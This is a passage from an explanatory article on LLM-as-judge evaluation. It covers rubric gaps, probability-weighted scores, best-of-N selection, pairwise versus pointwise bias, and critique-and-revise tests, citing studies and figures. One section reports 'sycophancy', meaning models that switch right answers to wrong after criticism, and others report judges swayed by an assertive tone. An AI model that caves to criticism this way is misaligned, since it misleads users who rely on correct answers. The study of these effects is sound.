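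All these judgments concern 34 "consensus" items, which physicians had agreed on and which recur across conversations, so they are weaker evidence about the tens of thousands of items each written for a single conversation. A judge may also handle rewards and penalties differently. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online medical consultations, GPT-5 agreed with physicians less on positive items than on negative ones. The scores were 0.768 and 0.920 on AC1, a chance-corrected measure like kappa. Physicians appeared more willing than GPT-5 to award positive points.

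Scores from different judges are not interchangeable. Inspect Evals, which uses GPT-4o-mini as its default judge, gave OpenAI's o3 model 0.505 on 250 conversations, compared with 0.60 in OpenAI's paper. On the full set, it gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.22, compared with 0.16 in the paper. The cheaper judge seems to have narrowed the gap between strong and weak models, although other differences in set-up may have contributed. Rankings can be more stable than scores. The five judges that Patel and colleagues tested differed in leniency by up to 8.2 percentage points, but after statistical adjustment they ranked 53 model configurations almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.996.

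### Mistakes that no item mentions

A rubric can penalise only what its writers thought to include. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences in *When Rubrics Fail*. They took medical answers by o3 and had another model insert a single mistake into each, such as a wrong dose or an invented study, leaving the rest unchanged. Twelve clinical reviewers looked at a sample and judged, in 80.3% of their reviews, that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

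The most common result was that both versions received the same score. The team reported the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting ties as half, so chance would give 0.5. HealthBench's rubrics reached 0.599. In some pairs, the version with the planted error scored higher. The original answers may have contained mistakes of their own, but this cannot explain the ties, since the planted error was the only difference within a pair.

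Rubric items written for a particular question did better than generic ones (0.61 against 0.54), but they helped only when they mentioned the specific fact the error had altered. The rubrics were especially poor at catching wrong doses and numerical thresholds, though reviewers strongly agreed that these errors mattered. A rubric's author can anticipate that a reply might send home a patient who should go to hospital, but it is much harder to list every wrong number a reply might contain.

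Farrow and colleagues also tried adding an item for each type of error. The item for invented evidence caught 90.6% of the planted cases, but the judge also often flagged real studies, particularly ones published after its training data ended.

The problem was worse on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's April 2026 successor to HealthBench. It covers consultations, documentation and medical research, and at least three physicians reviewed every example over three phases, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). In Farrow and colleagues' study, its rubrics averaged 2.16 items per question, compared with 11.45 for HealthBench, and they separated original answers from altered ones little better than chance. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's result that GPT-5.4 outscored physicians who had unlimited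 time and web access. This means GPT-5.4 met more of the rubrics' requirements, but it is poor evidence of how often GPT-5.4 or the physicians made mistakes that the rubrics did not list.

### Reading a score from token probabilities

A judge's written grade discards information. Before a language model writes the grade, it assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. A developer can read off the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5", rescale them to add up to 1, and use the whole distribution. Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to a reply:

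| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The most likely grade, or mode, is 4. The mean is 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.2 = 3.8. If another reply has probabilities of 0.05, 0.6 and 0.35 on grades 3, 4 and 5, its mode is also 4 but its mean is 4.3. The judge would write a grade of 4 for both replies, but the means show that it rates the second one higher. G-EVAL's average over 20 samples, described earlier, approximates the same mean when a model's developer does not reveal token probabilities.

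Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean and the mode of a judge's score distribution, using GPT-4o and three smaller models as judges. The judges scored answers from 1 to 9, and human labels identified the better answer in each pair. A judge earned one point for scoring the better answer higher and half a point for a tie. The mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, format and test category. When the judges scored answers separately without explaining themselves first, the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the RewardBench test set from 84.0% to 88.0%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 72.2% to 79.3%.

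Much of the gain came from breaking ties. On pairs where GPT-4o's most likely grades were equal, the means picked the better answer 72% of the time. Lengthening the scale to 99 levels slightly increased the share of pairs whose most likely grades tied, from 17% to 20%. For GPT-4o, weighting the grades by their probabilities was therefore a better way to get finer scores than lengthening the scale.

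The same experiments tested whether a judge should explain its reasoning before it gives a score, which developers often request in the hope of a more considered grade. When Wang and colleagues scored answers by the mean of the judge's grade distribution, one at a time or two in the same prompt, leaving out the explanation gave better results in 30 of 40 cases. They think this happens because an explanation commits the judge to one line of argument, after which nearly all the probability falls on one grade. When GPT-4o graded single answers on RewardBench, the standard deviation of the distribution was 0.039 of the scale's range after an explanation and 0.103 without one.

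The advice to skip reasoning applies mainly to small judges whose probabilities the developer can read. Skipping it improved GPT-4o's mean by only 0.6 percentage points, and the model's written grades were slightly more accurate with an explanation. Smaller models also needed the explanation when they had to name the better of two answers directly. All four judges date from 2024, and the explanations were brief. In a newer study, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-32B with its built-in reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised its accuracy on one set of research reports from 38% to 46%, but lowered its average over all tasks from 58% to 53%.

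### Picking the best of several answers

In a method called best-of-N, developers have a model write several answers to one request, score each of them and keep the highest. A judge can fail at this even if its scores correlate well with true quality, because the correlation usually covers answers to many different requests, some much easier than others. For example, the shop's judge might correctly score both answers to a simple delivery question above both answers to a complicated warranty dispute, yet fail to identify the better answer to either.

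| Answer | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery question, first answer | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Delivery question, second answer | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Warranty dispute, first answer | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Warranty dispute, second answer | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The correlation across all four rows is 0.95 because the judge correctly scores the delivery answers higher than the warranty answers. But for each request, it scores the worse answer higher. Choosing between answers to the same request depends on the correlation within that request, which is −1 here after subtracting the request's average from both columns.

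*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 requests from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer separately, and the study compared its scores with quality scores already stored in the data set. The correlation was 0.47 across all answers but 0.27 among answers to the same request. Differences between requests accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the stored scores.

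To show the practical effect, the study calculated "recovery", the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best answers − quality of random picks).

GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. Ties were a large part of the problem, because two answers to the same request got the same score in about two-thirds of comparisons. If four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, the expected quality of the pick is only 0.74.

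The study made the task hard on purpose by taking two of the four answers from the same model with the same instructions. Some of the judge's apparent failures may also come from errors in the stored scores, which are only proxies for true quality. When the study added deliberately bad answers, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge had become no better at separating similar answers. Including obvious failures in a test set can therefore make a judge look better at separating similar answers than it is.

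Other judges did better on a sample of 500 of the requests. GPT-5.2 had a within-request correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69.4%, while Llama-3.3-70B had 0.23 and 18.6%. The study's rough guide is that best-of-four selection becomes worthwhile at a within-request correlation of about 0.4. Rescaling a judge's scores to match the reference scores more closely raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery unchanged, because the same answer still scored highest.

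### Long reports

Most tests of judges use answers of a few hundred tokens. Chen and colleagues built LongJudgeBench from outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens, including research reports, scientific surveys and creative writing, and compared judges' verdicts with those of experts. They tested eight judge configurations, with and without a rubric and reference material. When judges gave scores, the team usually checked whether the scores ranked two outputs in the same order as the experts did.

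Average accuracy was 56%, and the best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material, reached 67%. Guessing between two outputs would be right half the time if there were no ties. The tasks varied widely, and the right support helped a great deal on some of them. A rubric raised accuracy on one set of research reports from 55% to 71%, and a reference answer raised accuracy from 55% to 82% on a task that asked whether the final answer of a long analysis was correct. Rubrics lowered accuracy on medical reviews and on the content of scientific surveys. The medical task called for judgments of insight, which are hard to break into rubric items.

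Accuracy fell with length on three of the six data sets, but on creative writing some judges did better with longer pieces, so length alone did not explain the errors. In one failure that suggests a different cause, a user had asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The 12,000-token answer covered the software at length but gave the orientation problem only a few sentences. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Grading "coverage" from 1 to 10 makes this mistake more likely, whereas an item on whether the report explains how to choose the field's direction would have directed the judge to the missing part.

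### Students' mathematics

School mathematics should suit a model judge, because each problem has a reference solution and a marking scheme. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 high-school exam answers to 14 problems and had experts mark them step by step. Four model judges received the problem, the marking scheme and the student's answer, reasoned through the steps and gave a total mark.

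| Grader | Same mark as the expert | Off by two points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% |
| Second human marker | 82.0% | 0% |

The second human marked only 50 of the answers, but the gap is far too large to be due to the small sample. Mao and colleagues examined the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points, which usually meant it had wrongly credited or missed a whole step of reasoning. In 41% of them, the disagreement was over how heavily to penalise an error, and the judge often gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 31%, the judge was too lenient about gaps in the logic.

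The same judges did better on 224 solutions that language models wrote to the same problems while imitating students. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's mark on 67.6% of these. Mao and colleagues found that the models' errors were more alike and more predictable than the students'. Marks were off by two points or more on 12.8% of the imitations, less than half the rate on real answers, so a tutoring company that tested its judge only on imitations would underestimate how often it makes large errors.

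## Choosing between comparisons, scores and yes-or-no labels

A judge's verdict on a text can change when only the requested answer format changes. In an example from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, read two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. These answers conflict only if a 3 counts as similar. But anyone who converts scores into labels has to pick a cut-off, and it may not match the one implied by the judge's yes-or-no answers.

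A model's scores can also conflict with its own comparisons. *TrustJudge* tested this on 10,800 pairs of answers. GPT-4o's 1-to-5 scores disagreed with its comparisons on 28% of the pairs, and Llama-3.1-70B's on 23%. These figures include cases where one format gave a tie and the other a winner. A 100-point scale with probability-weighted scores reduced the rates to 23% and 15%, so most of the conflicts had a cause other than a coarse scale.

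### Starting from the decision

The choice of format should depend on what the verdict is for. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) compared direct ratings of conference papers with Elo ratings built from head-to-head comparisons and rescaled to run from 1 to 10. The two methods ordered the papers about equally well (the correlation with human scores was 0.422 for direct ratings and 0.410 for Elo). But when the study turned the ratings into accept-or-reject decisions, Elo flagged 66.4% of the papers that fell below the threshold, while direct rating flagged only 4.3%.

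If "below the threshold" is the positive class, these figures are sensitivities. They don't show how many good papers each method wrongly flagged, and rejecting two-thirds of the papers at random would match Elo's figure. The two orderings were about equally good, so the gap probably comes mostly from where the ratings fall on the scale. If nearly all the direct ratings are above the cut-off, almost no paper fails. A committee choosing the best 100 papers could use either method, but a committee rejecting every paper below a fixed score would first have to check where that score falls in the judge's ratings.

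Comparisons are enough for the online shop to choose between two versions of its chatbot, because it only needs to know which one is better. To hold back replies that give the wrong refund period, it needs a pass mark, and comparisons can't provide one unless one of the replies is known to be exactly at that mark.

### Irrelevant features

The main argument against comparisons is that irrelevant features sway judges more easily when they compare answers than when they score each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and recorded which one each judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or agreeable, told it not to change the facts, and ran the judges again. The preference flipped to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when judges compared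 the answers directly, and about 9% of the time when the team derived the preference from separate scores on a 1-to-7 scale. The three styles had almost the same effect, and larger judges had no consistent advantage over smaller ones.

Some of these flips may be defensible, because MT-Bench questions are open-ended and a reader could reasonably prefer a more confident or courteous answer. The team therefore ran another test with known right verdicts. It adapted 400 prompts so that each had three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. Code confirmed that the answers followed all three, and the judges were told to assess nothing else. Every pair should have tied, even though one answer was more assertive, elaborate or agreeable in style.

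| Judge | Ties in comparisons | Ties between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.3% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4% | 84.6% |

The comparison prompt offered a tie as an option, so it did not force the judges to pick a winner.

A bias like this can change a leaderboard. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of three low-ranked models more assertive, those models climbed sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but shifted less in one based on scores. Brocai and Becker's argument that mistakes on close pairs barely affect a ranking holds only if the irrelevant feature is spread across all the models being ranked. A model that always sounds assertive gains on every close pair, and more comparisons won't average out that advantage.

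All four judges are older models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, so the 35% and 9% figures may not hold for current models. The team left out GPT models because of their strong position bias, because it could not get the token probabilities it needed, and because GPT models had written or edited the test answers.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) had already found that judges favored wordy and authoritative answers more strongly when comparing answers than when assessing them separately. The paper's remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge reason about each answer separately before comparing the two. It improved results on LLMBar, a benchmark designed to mislead judges, and did better than separate assessment on MT-Bench.

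### Winners between nearly equal answers

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) examined what judges do when two answers are about equally good. The study used 29 questions, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times in random order and scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10. The two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4. On a typical question, the two answers' average scores differed by 0.19 points when GPT-4o-mini judged and by 0.36 when GPT-4.1-mini did.

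The judges usually named a winner, although they could declare a tie. A tie was the most common verdict on three questions for GPT-4.1-mini and on none for GPT-4o-mini. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common one for the same question, and on one question 56% did. The average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini at a temperature of zero, the setting that minimizes randomness in a model's output.

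Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can make a negligible difference look like a clear win. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem. They varied by about 0.6 points between runs, so the gap between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of roughly 0.12. GPT-4.1-mini's typical gap of 0.36 is three times as large, which suggests that its scores reflect a small but real difference on many questions. The paper's significance test pooled all the questions, so one model's advantage on some could cancel out the other's advantage elsewhere.

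GPT-4o-mini also gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten. This could reflect a real difference in quality or a consistent preference for an irrelevant feature, and the study had no human verdicts on these pairs to help tell which. Position bias is also possible. The order was supposed to be random, but the paper describes answer A both as GPT-4o-mini's answer and as the one shown first.

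Single scores are not a safe alternative for such close pairs either. About 45% of the variance in the scores came from differences between runs on the same question. The margin of error was about 1.2 points either way, so a single score of 8 for one answer and 9 for another is weak evidence that the second is better.

### What a second answer adds

Comparisons can detect differences that separate scores miss. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, choosing by comparison achieved almost three times as much of the possible improvement as choosing by score. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025), where judges also chose among candidate answers, their best results tended to be higher with comparisons than with single ratings, while their worst results were about the same.

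*MENLO* (2025), a study of how natural the answers of language models sound in 47 languages, helps explain the advantage. Its judges graded answers from 1 to 5, either one at a time or in pairs answering the same request. Grading in pairs raised agreement with human ratings by up to 12.4 points of macro-F1, and accuracy in identifying the preferred answer by up to 18 points. When judges instead graded one answer at a time with three graded examples in the prompt, accuracy was 15.1 points lower on average than with pairs.

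The judges in MENLO still gave each answer its own grade and could grade both the same, so the benefit came from seeing another answer for reference and did not require picking a winner. A developer who needs scores could use the same format, but each score may then depend on the other answer in the prompt. That would make it harder to track quality over time, unless the reference answer stays the same.

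A more sensitive judging method can pick up unwanted signals as well as useful ones. In *From Replication to Redesign* (2025), a system that compared academic papers in pairs was much better than rating-based methods at identifying papers that later had high impact. It also favoured less novel topics and concentrated its acceptances among fewer, more prestigious institutions than human reviewers did. Work from famous institutions may attract attention whatever its quality, so the system's bias towards them could partly explain its success at identifying high-impact papers.

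### Whether ties mean robustness or insensitivity

The arguments for and against comparisons both rely on tied scores, but a tie may mean either that the judge correctly ignored an irrelevant difference or that it missed a real one. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would be useless, but it would tie on all of Tripathi and colleagues' matched pairs and never flip its preference.

To distinguish the two explanations, a developer needs pairs that should tie and pairs that shouldn't. The shop could make 100 pairs of replies that differ only in tone, and another 100 in which one reply has the wrong refund period. Three judges might produce these results:

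| Judge | Tone-only pairs that tie | Wrong-period pairs where the correct reply wins |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every reply a 5 | 100 | 0 |
| Ignores tone and catches the error | 90 | 90 |
| Catches the error but is swayed by tone | 5 | 90 |

The useless judge would look best if we used only the left column, and we can't tell the other two apart using only the right column. Giving the wrong reply the more confident tone as well would show whether tone can outweigh the error.

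Tripathi and colleagues ran this combined test with their two largest judges. They took answers that broke one, two or three of the formatting instructions and rewrote them to sound more assertive. Before the rewriting, the judges generally identified the answer that followed the instructions, whether they compared answers or scored them. Afterwards, comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the worse answer had broken only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of scores hardly changed. The tied scores in their main test therefore seem to reflect robustness. The combined test covered only formatting mistakes, which are easy to define and check.

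For general quality, however, the evidence favors comparing answers directly. In the best-of-N study, direct comparison broke nearly all the ties between GPT-5's scores and led to better choices. Breaking the ties could not have helped if the tied answers had been equally good. The two results are compatible, because a judge can score a narrow requirement reliably and still give the same overall grade to answers of different quality.

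Comparisons can also miss differences between outputs. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had judges compare passages that differed in relevance to a search query, presenting each pair in both orders and counting it as a tie if the verdict changed. About 24% to 45% of comparisons ended in ties, which were more common when the passages were closer in relevance. The judges rarely preferred the less relevant passage in both orders. These tie rates are not comparable with the 2% to 7% that Tripathi and colleagues found, because the Tripathi method combined the probabilities from both orders and could still pick a winner when the verdicts conflicted.

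The shop can use each format where it is stronger. It could first use a yes-or-no label to reject replies that misstate the refund terms, then compare the remaining replies on clarity and tone. A confident manner could still influence the comparison, but replies that the judge had failed for a wrong date would not be included in it.

### How one judgment becomes a rating or a label

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* looks inside five open models for the source of conflicts between answer formats. The models are Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. Components in each layer of a language model pass signals to later layers. The team wrote pairs of prompts that differed in the text to be judged. For example, one prompt might contain two sentences that match, and the other two that do not. The team then traced which connections carried that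 difference through to the rating, and did the same with yes-or-no or similar labels in place of ratings.

Some components mattered for both ratings and labels. The paper calls these shared components the latent evaluator. They compute the judgment itself and are mostly in the middle and later layers. Components that mattered in only one format are typically near the end, where they turn the judgment into a "3" or a "No". In Gemma-3-12B's judgments of grammar, the team examined 17 attention heads, which are components that move information between parts of the text. Three served both formats, nine served only ratings and five served only labels.

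To test this account, the team switched off the shared components, and the models' judgments collapsed. In four of the five models, though, this usually harmed answers to general-knowledge questions less than switching off the same number of randomly chosen components did.

In another test, the team recorded the shared components' activity while a model processed a prompt that deserved a rating of 5, then inserted that activity into a prompt that would normally produce "No" or another negative label. If the shared components carry the judgment, the label should become positive. In Qwen2.5-7B, it did at least 99% of the time on four of the five tasks and 66% of the time on the fifth. In Gemma-3-27B, it did 97% of the time on sentence similarity but about 5% of the time or less on every other task. In Llama 3.1 8B, the label became positive at most 25% of the time on any task.

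The paper attributes most of the failures to the format-specific components. For example, a task with three possible labels may split the signal so that no label stands out. The paper also acknowledges that the shared components' activity may itself depend on the format in those models, which would make the division into one judgment and several output stages less clear than it appears in Qwen2.5-7B.

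Gemma-3-12B is an exception in another way, because its judging and its knowledge are not neatly separate. Switching off its shared components cut its accuracy on clinical-knowledge questions from 79% to 18%, while switching off random components cut it to 56%. The experiments used mostly short texts and at most 500 pairs per task. They compared ratings with labels, so they don't directly explain why a judge's comparisons conflict with its scores. But they give developers a reason to test the exact format they will use, because a judge with accurate 1-to-5 ratings may still give poor yes-or-no labels.

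### Training on pairs to judge single answers

Comparisons can also help train a judge that will see only one answer at a time. *Pair2Score* (2026) trains a model on comparisons of student essays, then transfers it to scoring. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to yes-or-no labels.

In ordinary training data, a good reply about refunds and a bad reply about warranties differ in topic, length and tone as well as accuracy, so their labels don't show which difference matters. To address this, the team had DeepSeek-V3.2 write a second answer to the same request for each labelled answer, one that should get the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 checked each pair in both orders, and the team kept a pair only if both verdicts were as intended. The shop could similarly pair a reply that gives the 30-day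 limit with a near-copy that gives 60 days.

The team trained a separate Qwen3-8B judge for each of six criteria, including correctness, hallucination and criminal content. It trained the judges to label single answers and to pick which answer in a pair met the criterion, then tested all of them on single answers.

| Training data | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
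| Single answers only | 87.9 |
| Single answers and pairs | 90.4 |

Training on pairs alone added little. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a model can rank two answers correctly without learning where the boundary between pass and fail lies. Training a separate judge on each format and then merging the two gave 86.6, slightly worse than training on single answers alone, so the pairs helped only when one model learned both formats together.

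The paired format may not account for all of the 2.5-point gain. The combined training set was about twice as large as the single-answer set, and the team trained each judge with only one random seed. For the correctness criterion, the same question could appear in the training and test data with different answers, so a synthetic training answer might resemble a test answer. The judge trained on the combined set also beat Gemini 3.6 Flash, which averaged 78.6 with no training on these labels. That larger lead shows the value of training for a specific criterion, but the judge trained only on single answers already had most of it.

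## Writing feedback that improves an answer

A useful critique tells the reviser where the fault is, what is wrong, why it is wrong and what to change. Here are a weak and a strong critique of answer A, which promised the shop's customer a refund 40 days after her kettle arrived.

| | Weak critique | Strong critique |
|---|---|---|
| Place | "The reply" | "Second sentence, '60 days', and the offer of a return label" |
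| Fault | "could be more accurate." | "The refund period is wrong." |
| Reason | None | "The policy allows refunds for 30 days after delivery, and this kettle arrived 40 days ago." |
| Change | "Consider checking the details." | "Say that the 30-day limit has passed, and remove the offer of a label." |

The weak critique would fit almost any reply about refunds, though nothing in it is false. The strong critique gives a reason that the reviser can check, so a reviser with the policy in its prompt could reject the advice if the critic had misread the policy.

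### Critiques and rationales

Many judges attach a rationale to a score, a short explanation of why the answer got that number. "2, because the refund terms are wrong" is an adequate rationale, but the reviser still has to find the wrong sentence and the correct terms.

A rationale may not describe what produced the score. A language model writes in order, so a rationale that comes after the score can't have influenced it. A rationale that comes first can influence the score, but the score may still depend on something the rationale leaves out, such as the answer's length. A judge could also correctly give answer A a 2 but wrongly attribute the score to the length of the apology. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a measure called outcome process inconsistency to track mismatches between a judge's verdict and its reasoning.

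*FeedEval* (Chu, Kim and Yi, 2026) trained models to grade student essays and write feedback on them, and the grades were less accurate when the feedback came first. A developer who needs both a score and a critique should therefore test each separately.

### Rating the critique itself

One way to measure a critique is to rate its text for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and specificity. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) had a model rate critiques on six scales from 1 to 10, including whether the critique misread the answer and whether it concentrated on the most serious faults. Such ratings are easy to collect, but LLM judges can accept poor feedback too readily.

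An early example of this approach is CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT and to attach each comment to a quoted passage. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors to rate several features of each critique separately, because a single rating can hide what the rater valued. For example, one critique might describe a serious bug correctly but add a false claim, while another makes two minor complaints that are both true. The team also paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in the code and record them, so that there were known bugs to look for. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

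The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to catch a given bug, but also to invent one or complain about something trivial. The team could adjust this balance by generating many critiques and keeping the one with the highest value of

predicted human rating + bonus × number of quoted passages.

A larger bonus for length led to longer critiques, which missed fewer bugs but reported more false ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer.

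McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance was best. To find out, they would have had to train separate models with the help of each kind of critique, which was too expensive. Later studies used a cheaper test, in which a model revises the answer using the critique and the evaluator checks whether the answer improved. This makes the harm from an invented fault measurable, because the fault can lead the model to change a right answer into a wrong one.

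### The revision test

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. A critic comments on every answer, and the model revises them all.

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| **Wrong before** | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| **Total** | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The critique led to 30 corrections and 5 new errors, so accuracy rose from 40% to 65%. Accuracy would also reach 65% with a critic that led to 25 corrections and no new errors, or one that led to 45 corrections and 20 new errors. The shop could safely use the critic that adds no errors on every reply, but the one that adds 20 would ruin half of the replies that were already right.

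Both counts also help to predict what the critic will do for a better model. In the table, it fixes half of the wrong answers (30 of 60) and breaks one in eight of the right ones (5 of 40). If a stronger model started with 90 right answers and these rates stayed the same, the critic would fix 5 and break about 11, so accuracy would fall to about 84%. In general, with a starting accuracy a, a fix rate f and a break rate b,

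change in accuracy = f(1 − a) − ba.

The change is positive only if a is below f/(f + b), which is 80% here. The rates would probably change too, since a stronger model's remaining errors may be harder to fix.

*ReCrit* (2026) reports both the useful corrections and the harmful switches that models make after criticism, calling the harmful switches "sycophancy", and trains models so that the corrections outnumber them. Its method raised Qwen3.5-4B's average accuracy after criticism from 38% to 51%, while the best of four other training methods reached 42%.

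### RealCritic

The 2025 benchmark RealCritic applies the revision test to 2,093 solutions to mathematics and science problems. About half of the solutions are wrong. The model under test checks a solution step by step and gives a verdict. If it finds an error, it corrects the solution from that step onward. The score is the share of final answers that are right, so a model that left every solution alone would score about 50%.

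*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also had each model solve the problems from scratch and then critique and correct its own solutions. The figures below are average accuracies over eight tasks.

| Model | Solving from scratch | After critiquing its own solutions | After critiquing other models' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
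| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |

Five of the six models made their own work worse. Tang and colleagues treat o1-mini, the only reasoning model in the group, as a notable exception, but its advantage depends on two tasks where its first attempts were unusually poor. On one set of college mathematics problems, its first attempts scored 20%, while every other model's scored above 40%. Without those two tasks, its score would fall by an average of 2.9 points.

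When the six models critiqued other models' solutions, all of them improved on the 50% baseline on average, but results varied widely between tasks. On school mathematics and basic science questions, they typically corrected 30% to 45% of all solutions, out of the 50% that were wrong. On two harder sets of science questions, they changed 15% to 30% of all solutions from right to wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy on one of these sets fell from 50% to 30.5%.

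The benchmark doesn't fully separate criticism from problem-solving, because the same model writes the critique and the correction. A model could ignore the solution and solve the problem again. In a sample of 100 critiques checked for this, 98 followed the instructions. Even so, four of the six models got more answers right by starting from scratch than by correcting a solution they hadn't written. These models all date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

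Tang and colleagues built the benchmark because they distrusted an older method that counts a critique as good if its verdict on the solution is right. They had science and engineering graduate students read critiques that Qwen2.5-72B wrote for 100 mathematics problems.

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good critique** | 55.3% | 14.6% | 69.9% |
| **Poor critique** | 26.0% | 4.1% | 30.1% |
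| **Total** | 81.3% | 18.7% | 100% |

About a third of the critiques with a correct verdict (26.0 of 81.3) were poor. Some correctly failed a solution but blamed the wrong step, and others passed a correct solution after claiming to find an error in it. The 14.6% of good critiques with a wrong verdict is less informative, because the students marked a critique with a wrong verdict as poor only when its analysis contradicted that verdict. A consistent argument for the wrong conclusion therefore counted as good.

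### How a strong reviser hides a poor critique

A capable model with the refund policy in its prompt might correct the 60 days even if the critique said only "could be more accurate". The weak critique would then get credit for the improvement in the revision test. To measure the critique's contribution, the evaluator also needs to have the same model revise the same answers without it.

Kim and colleagues ran this comparison on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks scored out of 100. They had Qwen3-8B revise the same first drafts, which scored 72.33 on average, using different kinds of feedback.

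| Feedback | Improvement in score |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the draft | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | +1.01 |
| A trained critic's critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
| The trained critic's critique of this draft | +2.78 |

About a third of the 2.78-point improvement would have happened without any critique. The critique of a different draft did worse than no feedback. It is a useful control because it has the style and detail of good feedback but the wrong content. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) uses a similar control for AI agents. It compares revising after a critique with trying the task again, and finds that the critique helps substantially more.

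In another experiment, Kim and colleagues changed either the critic or the reviser and kept everything else the same. A judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but the revised texts improved by only 0.02 to 0.15 points more on a 10-point scale than with a smaller critic. Giving the same critique to a larger reviser added 0.31 to 0.56 points. A revision score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model did the revising.

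A critique can also propose more changes than the reviser can carry out. For a martial-arts story, Qwen3-8B suggested local changes, such as adding a rival and giving the mentor a bigger part, and the reviser made most of them. Qwen3-32B proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. The judge rated Qwen3-32B's critique higher (9.00 against 8.33), but rated how well the revision followed it at only 3.50, against 8.75 for the simpler critique. The team chose this case to illustrate the problem, and larger critics did not generally produce such a large drop.

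### Training critics by the improvement they cause

If the purpose of a critique is a better answer, a developer can reward the critic for the improvement. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, define a critique's utility as the probability that a revision based on it is better than the original answer. They estimate it from M revisions:

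utility ≈ (1/M) × Σ PS(yⱼ, y₀),

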